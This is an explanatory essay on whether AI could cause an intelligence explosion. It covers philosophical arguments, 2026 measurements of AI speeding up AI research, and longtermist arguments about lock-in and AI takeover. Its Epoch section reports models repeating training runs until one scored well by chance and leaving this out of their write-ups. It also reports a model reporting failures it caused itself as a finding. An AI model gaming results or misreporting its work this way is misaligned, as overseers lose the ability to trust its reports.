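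The opposite holds for the rest of the economy. In the model that Jones and Tonetti use, each doubling of the stock of ideas means that further progress requires eight times as much research effort, so doubling the number of researchers would fall far short. Whether an explosion is possible therefore depends on whether AI research is more like chip design or more like the rest of the economy. It also depends on how much doubling the number of researchers adds, since they duplicate one another's work and wait for the same computers.

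The same figures affect the dispute over Bostrom's equation. Thorstad shows that Bostrom was wrong to assume that constant effort had produced past hardware progress. But he also concludes that recalcitrance, which Bostrom defined as the effort needed for each unit of improvement, was rising. This doesn't follow for chips. Chip density rose about three-million-fold while effort rose 18-fold, so each additional transistor took far less effort than before, even though each doubling took more. Recalcitrance was rising only if Thorstad's fifth reason is right and intelligence grew much more slowly than hardware.

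### Bottlenecks and physical limits

A program can run no faster than its slowest part allows, so making nine tenths of its work instantaneous speeds it up only tenfold. Thorstad, who takes this point from Aghion and colleagues, applies the weak-links argument from economics to AI research and expects similar bottlenecks there. Engineers may already be close to the best possible version of some algorithms, and improving hardware involves mining materials, building factories and generating electricity.

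Thorstad writes that a single bottleneck could halt an explosion, but the arithmetic supports only a slowdown. Even if a bottleneck capped the speedup at tenfold, researchers would fit a decade of progress into a year. They would also turn their attention to the slow part, so the cap might rise over time. In *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel consider several proposed bottlenecks and judge them unlikely to matter much. That is too confident for AI as people now build it, because large training runs take months however quickly anyone thinks of the next idea.

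Thorstad's fourth reason is that growth runs into physical limits. The transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom. Packing in more of them makes chips overheat, and new chip factories cost billions of dollars each. Benthall found limits in software too, by dividing the ability to predict into four parts:

- A system cannot calculate more accurately than perfectly.
- It cannot calculate faster than its hardware allows.
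- It cannot improve its starting assumptions except by learning from data.
- It cannot get new data just by thinking.

He concluded that a system working on its own code alone could not cause an explosion.

Nearly everyone accepts that there are limits, but there is disagreement about how far away they are. Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had recently come close to the maximum possible intelligence. Benthall's limits apply most strictly to a machine with fixed hardware and no access to the world, and he acknowledges that better hardware and data would help. Software may also have a lot of room to improve. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* assumes that once AI can do all AI research, systems could then become 10⁶ to 10¹⁶ times more efficient before reaching a limit.

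Forethought's simulations, which hold total computing power fixed, give about a 60% chance that at least three years of progress would happen in one year, and about a 20% chance that ten or more would. These results depend on the researchers' estimates, which include a 40% chance that progress would not accelerate at all. People can therefore consider an explosion likely enough to model in detail while accepting both limits and diminishing returns.

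### Faster hardware and slower gains

The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had grown in proportion, computers would have become about 33 million times more intelligent, which Thorstad thinks few people would believe. He also cites a 2022 survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues, which found that exponentially more computing power had produced only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and the search for oil. If that pattern holds, exponential growth in intelligence would require hardware to grow faster than exponentially.

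The answer depends partly on how progress is measured. Steady gains in chess ratings, for example, are exponential gains in the odds of winning. Thorstad invites his opponents to name a better measure that shows consistent exponential growth. METR's time horizon is now a reasonable candidate, despite its uneven scale.

AI research could also speed up without each machine becoming much more intelligent. Twice as many chips can run twice as many copies of the same AI researcher, and more efficient software has the same effect. The commenter on *Summary* considered this the best version of the case, because it relies on the price of research labour and needs no measure of intelligence. Its weakness is that a million competent researchers may never have the idea that one brilliant researcher would have had. Thorstad's fifth reason is therefore a good objection to the claim that faster chips make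 machines proportionally smarter, but it doesn't rule out a huge increase in the amount of research that machines do.

### How much growth is enough?

Thorstad argues against the specific hypothesis that growth in machine intelligence will keep accelerating until machines are several orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Another reader of *Summary* asked why the acceleration has to last, since a few days of it might be enough. The answer was that brief acceleration would produce something like the rise in world population between 1800 and 2000, which was impressive but not a break in history. The reader replied that the break would come when humans were no longer the most intelligent beings on Earth, however growth continued afterwards.

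The reader has the stronger argument in this exchange if the question is what would happen to people. Chalmers imagines a being that achieves in one second what the hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project achieved in five years. Even if it used only ideas that a human could have had, it would still be many levels beyond us. Growth need not be infinite either, and Ord showed that even growth faster than any exponential can stay finite. Ord also warns that larger jumps between one AI system and the next would take away society's chance to learn from the harm that moderately powerful systems cause.

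A smaller explosion is easier to defend, but it supports weaker conclusions. If AI research ran five times as fast for two years and then slowed down, the world might change enormously without any machine coming close to AI++. Someone who argues for the modest version therefore can't assume the nearly unlimited powers of the extreme one.

### Which premises survive?

Chalmers's first two premises hold up well, though progress in machine learning supports them more than his arguments from brains and evolution do. The third does not hold as a general law. Nobody has shown that gains in intelligence always bring proportionate gains in the ability to design it, and the record of human research suggests that they often don't. Bostrom's equation helps organise the question, but his reasons for expecting low recalcitrance rest mostly on guesses or on one-time gains that developers have already used.

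Thorstad is right that neither philosopher gives good grounds for confidence in an intelligence explosion. But he goes too far in saying it should be uncontroversial that the hypothesis is false, because diminishing returns and bottlenecks are compatible with a very large rise in intelligence. Evidence could answer the remaining questions about the third premise. Researchers can measure how much AI research speeds up when AI systems do more of it, and how much more effort each new improvement takes. They can also check whether systems that get better at programming also get better at other things, as they must for Chalmers's conclusion to matter outside computing.

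Chalmers thought the obstacle most likely to prevent an explosion was that people or machines might choose not to start one, and even good measurements would not capture this. When he discussed it with cadets and staff at West Point, someone asked whether the American government might block such research because of the risks. The consensus was that it would not, since a foreign power would then be more likely to get there first.

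## Is AI speeding up AI research enough to cause an intelligence explosion?

AI systems now write code, run experiments and suggest ideas for the companies that build them. When this work produces better algorithms, the next AI system is more capable and can find further improvements. In 2026 economists worked out how strong this feedback loop must be to keep accelerating on its own, and several groups measured parts of it. The evidence suggests that AI is already speeding up AI research a good deal, but progress would probably still slow if companies stopped adding staff and chips.

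### How strong the loop has to be

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) use "self-sustaining acceleration" to mean that AI capabilities improve ever faster without companies adding more people or chips. They reserve "intelligence explosion" for growth that reaches infinity in a finite time. Self-sustaining acceleration, which can last for a while and then stop, is closer to what most writers mean by "intelligence explosion".

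They express their condition in elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which one thing changes when another rises by 1%. For example, if 1% more researchers make 0.5% more discoveries, the elasticity is 0.5. The acceleration sustains itself if the product of three numbers is greater than 1.

| Number | Meaning | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Return to research | How many times algorithmic efficiency doubles each time research effort doubles | 1 |
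| Effect of AI on research | How much research effort rises as AI becomes more capable | Unknown |
| Effect of algorithms on AI | How much more capable AI becomes as algorithms become more efficient | 6.5 |

Algorithms are more efficient when developers need less computation to train a model to a given standard. Research effort combines human researchers, AI systems doing research, and the computing power used in experiments. Algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and so have staff and chips at the leading companies. This gives a return to research of 1, meaning that efficiency doubles each time research effort doubles. The figure already accounts for ideas getting harder to find, as they have in other fields.

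To estimate the effect of algorithms on AI, Cunningham and colleagues used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166, up from 162 for its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Past models gained about one point for every 15% increase in training computation, and the economists assumed that a 15% gain in algorithmic efficiency would raise the score by the same amount.

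Suppose AI improves by one point because algorithms have become 15% more efficient. The next ideas are now harder to find, and with a return to research of 1, keeping up the same percentage rate of progress takes 15% more research effort. Progress speeds up if the extra point makes research more than 15% more productive. If the gain is smaller, progress slows unless companies add people or chips. Claude Opus 4.8 scored one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's research 15% more productive to meet this threshold.

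The actual gain seems to have been smaller. Opus 4.8 scored 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. In April 2026, Anthropic reported a survey in which its staff said that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. Meeting the threshold would have required more than a ninefold gain. Multiplying the three numbers gives a loop strength of about 0.6 instead of 1.

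### How far the estimate could be wrong

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, because people are poor judges of their own productivity. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be only 2 to 4% per point. Research output may also rise less than staff productivity, since faster staff may still have to wait for experiments.

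Anthropic has also reported that its engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Thomas Kwa of METR calculates that if coding takes half of researchers' time, and their other work has to keep pace with it, even instant coding could only double their output. The amount of code rose much more than that, so engineers are probably using AI to write code for things they would not have bothered with before, and each extra line is worth less.

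However, the 9% is an average over a period in which AI went from helping little to helping a great deal. If the first eight points added nothing and the last eight produced the whole fourfold gain, the recent figure would be 19% a point, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues accept that the effect is probably rising and that their model doesn't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

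The threshold depends on how fast algorithms have been improving, and published estimates of that rate differ widely. The table assumes that research effort triples each year and varies only how much progress that effort produced.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | What the estimate covers | Gain in research needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | Initial training of the largest models | 18% |
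| 3 times | Initial training | 15% |
| 3.5 times | All stages of training | 13% |
| 10 times | All stages of training | 7% |

With the highest estimate, 9% a point would already be enough. The calculation is useful for identifying which numbers matter, but those numbers are too uncertain to determine whether AI research is above or below the threshold.

A loop below the threshold can still speed up progress. If its strength is 0.6, a 10% improvement by human researchers leads to a further 6%, then 3.6%, and so on, adding up to 25%. In the long run, the loop would make progress about two and a half times as fast, but progress would still depend on companies adding more people and chips.

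### Earlier models and the role of money

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson asked in a 2025 report whether automating AI research would cause an intelligence explosion through software progress alone. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Eth and Davidson also found that past algorithmic progress was not enough to sustain acceleration without an additional feedback loop, such as AI doing the research. Eth and Davidson modeled that loop with a formula for how people, AI and experiments combine to produce discoveries. Cunningham and colleagues think the right formula is unknown because nobody understands well enough how much greater intelligence helps. Their condition requires only the current size of the effect, which researchers could measure directly, but this makes it less useful for predicting what happens once AI does nearly all the research.

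*When does automating AI research produce explosive growth?*, an April 2026 paper by Davidson, Basil Halperin and two co-authors, adds the effect of reinvesting AI earnings. More capable AI earns more, and its owners can spend the earnings on chips and data, which make AI more capable again. This can happen across a whole economy or within one company. In the paper's framework, growth accelerates if the combined strength of all the feedback loops exceeds 1. In a simplified case, the strengths of the loops add up, so if better algorithms contribute 0.6, the loops that run through reinvestment need to contribute more than 0.4.

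An acceleration could therefore sustain itself even if the algorithm loop never reached 1. Cunningham and colleagues left money out of their calculation because loops that run through the whole economy are slower, but AI companies already buy more chips as their revenue grows. Investors still fund most of their spending, so for now the acceleration depends on how much more investors will provide when a new model is better.

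### What could weaken the loop

Even a loop that passes the threshold may fall below it again if something essential runs short, most obviously computing power for experiments. In 2024, OpenAI used about 90% of its research and development computing power for experiments and other work that did not directly produce a released model. If AI systems can think of a thousand ideas a day but the company can test only ten, more ideas will help little. Two of Cunningham's co-authors, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, tried to estimate how far extra research labour can make up for a lack of experiments, but their results were inconclusive.

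Algorithmic improvements may also need more computing power for training. Hans Gundlach and colleagues estimated that the efficiency of initial training grew 2.5-fold each year for the largest models, but only 1.5-fold for small ones. If many new algorithms work only at large scale, AI researchers could invent them faster than anyone could build the data centres to use them. But researchers may have found so many large-scale methods because they expected ever larger computers. With a fixed supply of chips, they might look for methods that work at smaller scales.

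There is a similar dispute about data. The researcher Beren Millidge argues that most apparent algorithmic progress has come from better data. Some of these gains, such as those from filtering poor text out of training sets, probably cannot be repeated, but AI may be able to produce other kinds of data by itself, including practice problems for later stages of training.

AI may also improve some parts of training much more than others, and the slower parts would then limit overall progress, as weak links do in the economy. Some parts also have little room to improve. For example, a program that already runs at half of the hardware's maximum speed can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect growth spurts, in which AI rapidly improves whatever is easy to test and then stalls until it can improve the rest. Long training runs also limit how often gains can compound,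 because each run adds to the time between generations of AI.

The remaining possible bottleneck is human judgement. If AI can write code but can't tell which experiments are worth running, people will have to choose them, and few people do that well.

### Can AI choose good experiments?

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this judgement separately from coding skill. It used eight new research tasks, such as selecting training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. The model under test could only propose experiments and interpret the results, while a second AI system, the same in every run, wrote and ran the code. Each attempt had 40 hours on one H100, a high-end AI chip. Under the same conditions, 24 experts attempted the tasks, including people who had recently worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The study compared 20 models with the best expert attempt on each task.

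Each model's score compares the chip time it needed to reach a given result with the chip time an expert needed. If the expert needs 40 hours and the model needs 20, the model scores 2. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest, at 2.3, although the margin of error ran from 1.15 to 4.37. Its attempts cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts' attempts. The leading models' scores doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every three months after that.

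Better judgement matters most if experiments are the bottleneck. A researcher who needs half as many chip hours to reach a result gains as much as one whose chips run twice as fast. Since December 2025, scores have doubled with every 4.6-point rise on the Epoch index. That is about 16% a point, up from less than 5% before. The 16% figure is close to the 15% threshold, but the two aren't directly comparable because experiments are only part of research effort. If they account for 60% of it, using them 16% better raises the total by about 9%. Help with coding and other work would add to this. The calculation assumes that progress on small tasks carries over to the much larger experiments at AI companies, which nobody has shown.

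Although the gains in speed are real, the best result that models reached in the full 40 hours improved much more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months with no clear acceleration. The two measures can differ because the last gains on a task take the longest. If an expert spends the second half of the time improving a result by 2%, a model can match the expert's final result in half the time and still finish only slightly ahead.

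Each task also came with a quick and reliable score, which AI developers seldom have in their research. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, the scores of the two models they tested fell by about half, although with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance. The best experts first measured how much results varied from run to run and then ignored any improvement smaller than that, whereas Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

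An AI system sorted 540 of the models' final submissions by originality and found none with a genuinely new component. A search of about 1,600 further experiments from the best runs also found none. The experts didn't invent anything either, and like the better models, they mostly combined existing methods. The test therefore shows that AI can match experts at ordinary research in a short project, but not which of them is more likely to have the rare idea that changes the field.

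When Jaffe and Sherburn put their results into a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, the probability that better research judgement alone would set off runaway progress rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation. It mainly shows how much such forecasts depend on one trend that is less than a year old.

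### Whole projects and ordinary work

AI has done worse when it has to carry out a whole project. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI had two models try to invent a new method for the later stages of training. Each had 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access. Epoch AI compared the results with a recent method developed by humans, from a paper neither model had seen. After adjusting for slower training, it found that GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved none.

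Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, and mostly left this out of their write-ups. Checking for such tricks takes up some of the human time that AI is meant to save. Newer models had probably learned about the human method during training but still failed to match it, so they were weak at carrying out ideas as well as at coming up with them.

Researchers try many methods and publish the few that work, so comparing AI with a published success holds it to a higher standard than a typical human attempt. Epoch also used only one paper, and the models have improved since. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the view that AI can already do AI research without people.

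Epoch has also tested models on its own staff's work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an October round with six models and 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Graders used the standards they would apply to an employee. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best two models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of these standards on average. In one pilot experiment, Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then reported these failures as a key finding about the models. Epoch would have rejected or revised all the work. But it had already dropped one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually did it well enough on the first attempt.

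In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on six models, including the newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. None met the employee standard, not even the two with the highest scores on Epoch's index. In the October round, Hong and colleagues had found the models better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at open-ended ones that call for judgement. They could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could run.

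These results fit a distinction that Cunningham and colleagues draw between narrow and broad capabilities. The loop needs only the narrow capabilities that help improve AI, many of which involve tasks that a computer can check quickly, such as making code run faster. AI research could therefore accelerate while AI remained mediocre at managing a project or judging a design, and GDP might hardly respond. Cunningham and colleagues think this narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. It could later broaden, because an AI system that was good only at AI research might discover how to make models learn new kinds of work from very few examples.

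### Has AI research already accelerated?

The most direct evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which Anthropic gave METR unusual access to its data. METR concluded that capabilities had been advancing about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026), with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI probably accounted for most of the increase, and it had seen no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. But it had no decisive evidence about the cause (EconoTimes, *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025*, 2026).

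Ajeya Cotra, who made the biological anchors forecast and now works at METR, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic has already passed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration". That threshold is progress, plausibly because of AI, at twice the fastest rate Anthropic sustained before AI helped much. Anthropic had said only that it might soon pass the threshold. Cotra adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

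The loop's strength determines whether the speedup compounds. A loop with a strength of 0.5 would eventually double the rate of progress and then stop accelerating, while one with a strength above 1 would reach the same doubling and continue to much faster growth. METR's result is compatible with both. The speed of progress over the next year will be more informative if researchers can separate AI's contribution from the effects of growth in chips and staff.

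### A sceptical case one year later

In late November 2025, *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) argued that sixty years of research had produced no example of the intelligence explosion Good described. Its main claims were that no system had improved itself for more than a cycle or two before levelling off, that people had made every major breakthrough, and that progress showed no sign of speeding up even though it cost more each year.

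The claim about speed has not held up. Anthropic's pace of progress has roughly doubled, and the break in the TasteVal trend came less than two weeks after the date on his paper. His evidence was also weak at the time. He calculated his main curve of AI progress from the growth of computing power, using a fixed formula, so it could not have shown an acceleration from better algorithms. He inferred diminishing returns from the falling yearly gains on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Scores on it cannot exceed 100%, so the gains had to shrink as models approached that limit.

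His other two claims have held up better. METR (2026) thought it unlikely that Claude Mythos 5.2, one of the most capable models it had examined, could fully automate AI research. The models in Epoch's test fell far short of one human paper. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, a survey of attempts at self-improving AI, that a system can keep getting better at its tasks without getting better at producing further improvements. A system is not fully improving itself if people still design how it learns.

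But El Louadi was wrong to treat the lack of a closed loop as a reason to dismiss the whole idea. If AI makes human researchers productive enough, progress can speed up even while people still supply every major idea.

### What AI companies could measure

AI companies already have, or could collect, most of the missing numbers. Publishing the computation used to train each model since 2024 would show how fast algorithms are improving, and so whether the threshold is nearer to 7% or 18%. A breakdown of research spending into staff, experiments, data and running AI systems would help estimate the effect of AI on research. By one method Cunningham and colleagues describe, AI systems would have to take up at least half of research spending for the loop to reach a strength of 1.

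In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used for coding by AI systems had grown a hundredfold in six months, but it did not give the share itself. The increase would change the calculation greatly if it was from 0.5% to 50%, but hardly at all if it was from 0.01% to 1%.

Experiments could measure AI's effect on productivity without relying on people's impressions, but they have become harder to run. In a METR trial in early 2025, experienced programmers took 20% longer when they used AI. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that a follow-up with newer tools gave unreliable results because many programmers refused to work without AI.

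METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) avoids this problem by giving everyone AI and varying only the model. Participants had eight hours to make a training program run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what participants using the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. On this task, the newer model would meet the 15% threshold if it were at most about four index points ahead. The study was a pilot with a single task of the kind AI does best, but companies could repeat the design on their real research.

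AI companies could give some teams more staff and others more computing power, to learn which holds research back. It would be cheaper to ask managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. If doubling the researchers alone would make little difference, adding AI labour will not speed up research much either until chips become more plentiful.

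Secrecy is a bigger obstacle to answering this question than method is. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about Anthropic, but the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers move faster.

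## Why would a singularity matter for the very long-term future?

If AI research keeps speeding up, the people alive at the time will feel the effects first, but longtermists think a singularity could also affect everyone who lives afterwards, perhaps for millions of years. They argue that the future could contain vastly more people than the present, but that almost nothing we do has a lasting effect on them. A singularity might be one of the few exceptions, because it could settle more or less permanently who holds power and what they use it for.

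### How many people the future could hold

Newberry (2021) writes in *How many lives does the future hold?* that about 100 billion people have lived so far, and he estimates how many could follow. The philosophers Greaves and MacAskill (2021) use his estimates in *The case for strong longtermism*. In these estimates, "digital life" means conscious AI.

| Where people live | Centuries | Lives per century | Total future lives |
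|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 10⁴ | 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁴ |
| Earth, with digital life | 10⁴ | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁸ |
| Solar System | 10⁸ | 10¹⁹ | 10²⁷ |
| Solar System, with digital life | 10⁷ | 10²³ | 10³⁰ |
| Milky Way | 10¹¹ | 10²⁵ | 10³⁶ |
| Milky Way, with digital life | 10¹¹ | 10³⁴ | 10⁴⁵ |

Nobody knows how likely each scenario is, but those with the most lives dominate any probability-weighted average. Even a 1 in 10,000 chance that biological humans fill the Milky Way adds 10³² expected lives. Greaves and MacAskill use 10²⁴ expected lives as their main estimate, which they consider too low, and repeat their calculations with 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁴.

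"The Case for Strong Longtermism" defends the view that effects on the far future matter more than anything else about what we do today. Its benchmark for doing good in the near future is malaria nets, which save about 0.025 lives for every $100. The table shows the paper's estimates of how many future lives $100 would save, on average, if society spent it on reducing extinction risk or making superintelligence safe.

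| Use of $100 | If 10²⁴ lives are to come | If 10¹⁸ | If 10¹⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Preparing for pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| Making superintelligence safe | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |

Only the work on superintelligence beats malaria nets in every column, which helps explain why so many longtermists work on AI. It also has the least evidence behind it. Greaves and MacAskill assume that AI has at least a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe as bad as extinction within a century, and that $1 billion of well-chosen work would prevent 1% of such catastrophes. They acknowledge that there is no hard data for either number. Still, even with only 10¹⁴ lives to come, malaria nets would do better only if their estimate were more than 4,000 times too high.

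The comparison treats creating a happy life as a benefit of the same kind as saving one. Greaves and MacAskill think their argument holds without that assumption, but they are less sure it holds if people refuse to act on tiny probabilities of enormous benefits. The comparison also concerns the next $100 in a world that spends very little on such risks, and they don't know whether it would still hold if society already spent 10% of its output on them. Greaves and Tarsney, in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, likewise distinguish the minimal view that the standard arguments support from a more expansive one.

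### Safety before speed

An earlier calculation seems to favour reaching a singularity as soon as possible. Stars burn whether or not anyone uses their energy, so every delay in settling space wastes resources that could have supported people. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated the loss for the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours and contains about 10¹³ stars. If each star could power 10⁴² calculations per second, and simulating a human mind takes 10¹⁷, each century of delay loses about 10³⁸ possible lives, or 10²⁹ every second. With only biological humans, ten billion around each star, the loss would still be more than ten trillion lives a second.

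Bostrom nevertheless concluded that safety matters far more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of ten million years loses less than 1% of what the future could contain, while extinction loses all of it. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would therefore be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

This conclusion depends on giving moral weight to people who may never exist. If the only people who matter are those who are alive now or will be born anyway, a long delay could mean that they die before the benefits arrive. Bostrom mentioned a technological singularity as one event that might let people now alive share in those benefits, perhaps by extending their lives. He thought it unwise to give such breakthroughs less than a 1% chance. Someone with this moral view has to weigh the danger of moving too fast against the deaths that waiting would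 bring.

### Why most effects fade

A vast future gives us a reason to act only if we can affect it predictably. Suppose a reform saves 100 lives in its first year and 10% fewer each year after that. It saves 1,000 lives in total, however long humanity survives. A change that saved one life a year but never faded would save a million lives over a million years.

Greaves and MacAskill accept that the effects of many decisions fade, but they look for exceptions among what they call persistent states, conditions that the world tends to stay in for an extremely long time once it enters them. If the world may soon settle into one of two such states, and one is much better than the other, anything that changes the odds of reaching the better one has lasting effects.

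Extinction is the clearest example of a persistent state, since humans would almost certainly not evolve again. A singularity could cause extinction, but it could also lead to persistent states in which many beings go on living. AI systems far more capable than people might take control to secure resources for their own goals, or people might use such systems to take control themselves. Greaves and MacAskill imagine an authoritarian leader whose country develops superintelligence well before any other. AI police prevent rebellions, an AI army makes a coup impossible, and before the leader dies he hands power to an AI system with the same aims.

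Whoever or whatever held power in these scenarios might well settle other stars, because more resources help with almost any goal, from research to building temples. Settlement could require an enormous workforce, perhaps of conscious AI systems. How well those workers lived would depend on the ruler's goals, so the outcome could range from a good world to one worse than extinction.

### How AI could make power permanent

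Lock-in is a state of values, institutions or power that lasts for a very long time. History gives good reason to doubt that lock-in could last for millions of years. Rulers die, their heirs change course, officials stop believing in the official doctrine, and foreign armies invade. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that AI able to do everything people can do would make it possible to remove all these causes of change.

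The argument starts with digital copying. An AI system does not age, and its owners can keep many identical copies of it. Suppose each copy of one digit has a 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming corrupted each year, and a program restores the majority version at the end of the year. With nine copies, at least five must become corrupted in the same year for the true value to be lost. If the failures are independent, that happens about once in eight trillion years. A longer file needs more copies, but storage is cheap.

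People can disagree about what a stored text means, as they have about constitutions and scriptures. Finnveden and his coauthors therefore suggest storing whole minds. If a question arose that the founders had never considered, the institution could run an AI system that understood and shared their values, and ask it. AI systems could also do the institution's work while others checked them for changes in their values, and the institution could restore an earlier version of any whose values had changed. An institution that also had overwhelming economic and military power, and had spread its copies widely enough to survive natural disasters, might last for millions of years and plausibly for trillions.

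This claim is about what technology would allow, and it depends on two large conditions. The builders must know how to give an AI system the values they intend, which nobody can yet do reliably. They must also defeat or make a deal with every serious rival. If power stayed divided among groups that disagreed, none of them could impose its values on the rest, though they might jointly lock in an agreement.

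### The most important century

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and the charity evaluator GiveWell, brought these ideas together in a series of posts, *The Most Important Century* (2021). He argues that this century could well be the most important ever for humanity. He thinks the most likely reason is that advanced AI will cause explosive growth in science and the economy. Digital people (simulated human minds) or AI systems with goals of their own might then replace humans as we know them as the main force in world events. Karnofsky expects whatever replaces us to create very stable civilisations that fill the galaxy for billions of years, but he thinks it very unclear whether this would be good or bad.

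In his guide to the series, *Cold Takes on AI*, Karnofsky says the most central point is that the long-run future could arrive much sooner than people tend to imagine. Risks that sound distant, such as a permanent dictatorship run by machines, might then need attention within decades. When people object that this sounds too dramatic, he points out that the present is already very strange. In an interview, *Holden Karnofsky on the most important century*, he compares our situation to living on a "rocket ship that took off five seconds ago".

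The argument depends on the changes being lasting as well as fast. If AI transformed the world in the 2030s but people in 2200 could transform it again, this century would be eventful without deciding much about the long run. In *Weak point in “most important century”: lock-in*, Karnofsky calls his own discussion of stability "pretty hand-wavy" and notes that it had no detailed technical report behind it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman later made a much stronger case that lock-in is possible, but how likely it is remains largely a matter of judgement.

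### A century of progress in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI will probably drive a century of technological progress in less than ten years. They base this on how fast research effort is growing. The computing power available to run AI systems grows about 2.5-fold a year, and each year more efficient models let the same computing power do about ten times as much, so the number of AI systems of a given ability that companies can run grows about 25-fold a year. Human research effort grows by only about 4% a year. AI's growth adds little to total research effort while AI does only a small share of the research, but it will account for most of the total's growth once AI contributes as much as people do.

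By a rough calculation, if human research effort keeps growing by 4% a year, the next century of research will equal about 1,250 years of research at today's rate. AI effort that started level with human effort and grew 25-fold a year would do that much work in about two and a half years, or in just under five years if it grew fivefold a year. The acceleration therefore doesn't need a strong feedback loop. In their summary of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse expect about a century of progress in a decade even if AI never improves its own software and the growth in computing power soon stops, as long as AI can do the work of human researchers.

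But extra researchers bring diminishing returns, and some experiments cannot be hurried. A drug trial, for example, has to run until the patients' health changes. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect mathematics and computer science to speed up more than drug development or particle physics. A century of progress in ten years is plausible but less likely than they suggest, because weak links of the kind Jones and Tonetti describe could easily make it take several decades.

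To show what such a decade might feel like, they imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening ten times as fast. The Manhattan Project begins in October 1926, and three months later the first atomic bomb falls on Hiroshima. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, believed that a 24-hour deadline would have led to a much riskier course. People would not think any faster, so it would be as if they were awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

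MacAskill and Moorhouse list the decisions that people would have to make in this period. Governments might face new biological weapons, swarms of armed drones, or a small group that could use AI to seize power. They would also have to decide what rights digital beings should have and who owns the resources of other planets. AI advisers might help with some of these problems, but others would arrive before the advisers were capable or trustworthy enough. An agreement to share power is also much easier to reach before anyone knows who will have the most powerful AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore recommend acting in advance, for example by keeping data centres and chip production spread across several democracies.

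But a hurried decision is not necessarily permanent. Governments can renegotiate a treaty, and courts can extend rights that an earlier generation denied. Haste matters for the very long term mainly when it leads to a mistake that destroys the ability to correct it, as a seizure of world power might. Longtermists therefore have more reason to worry about the few irreversible decisions on the list than about how many decisions it contains.

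### Is survival enough?

Many longtermists aim above all to prevent extinction and AI takeover. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) asks whether they should also work on improving the futures in which we survive. Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* (2025) calculates the expected value of the future by multiplying our chance of survival by the value of the future if we survive, measured as a share of the best we could feasibly achieve. If we have an 80% chance of surviving and would then achieve 10% of the possible value, the future is worth 8% of the maximum on average. Making survival certain would raise this to 10%, while making the future as good as possible, with the same chance of survival, would raise it to 80%.

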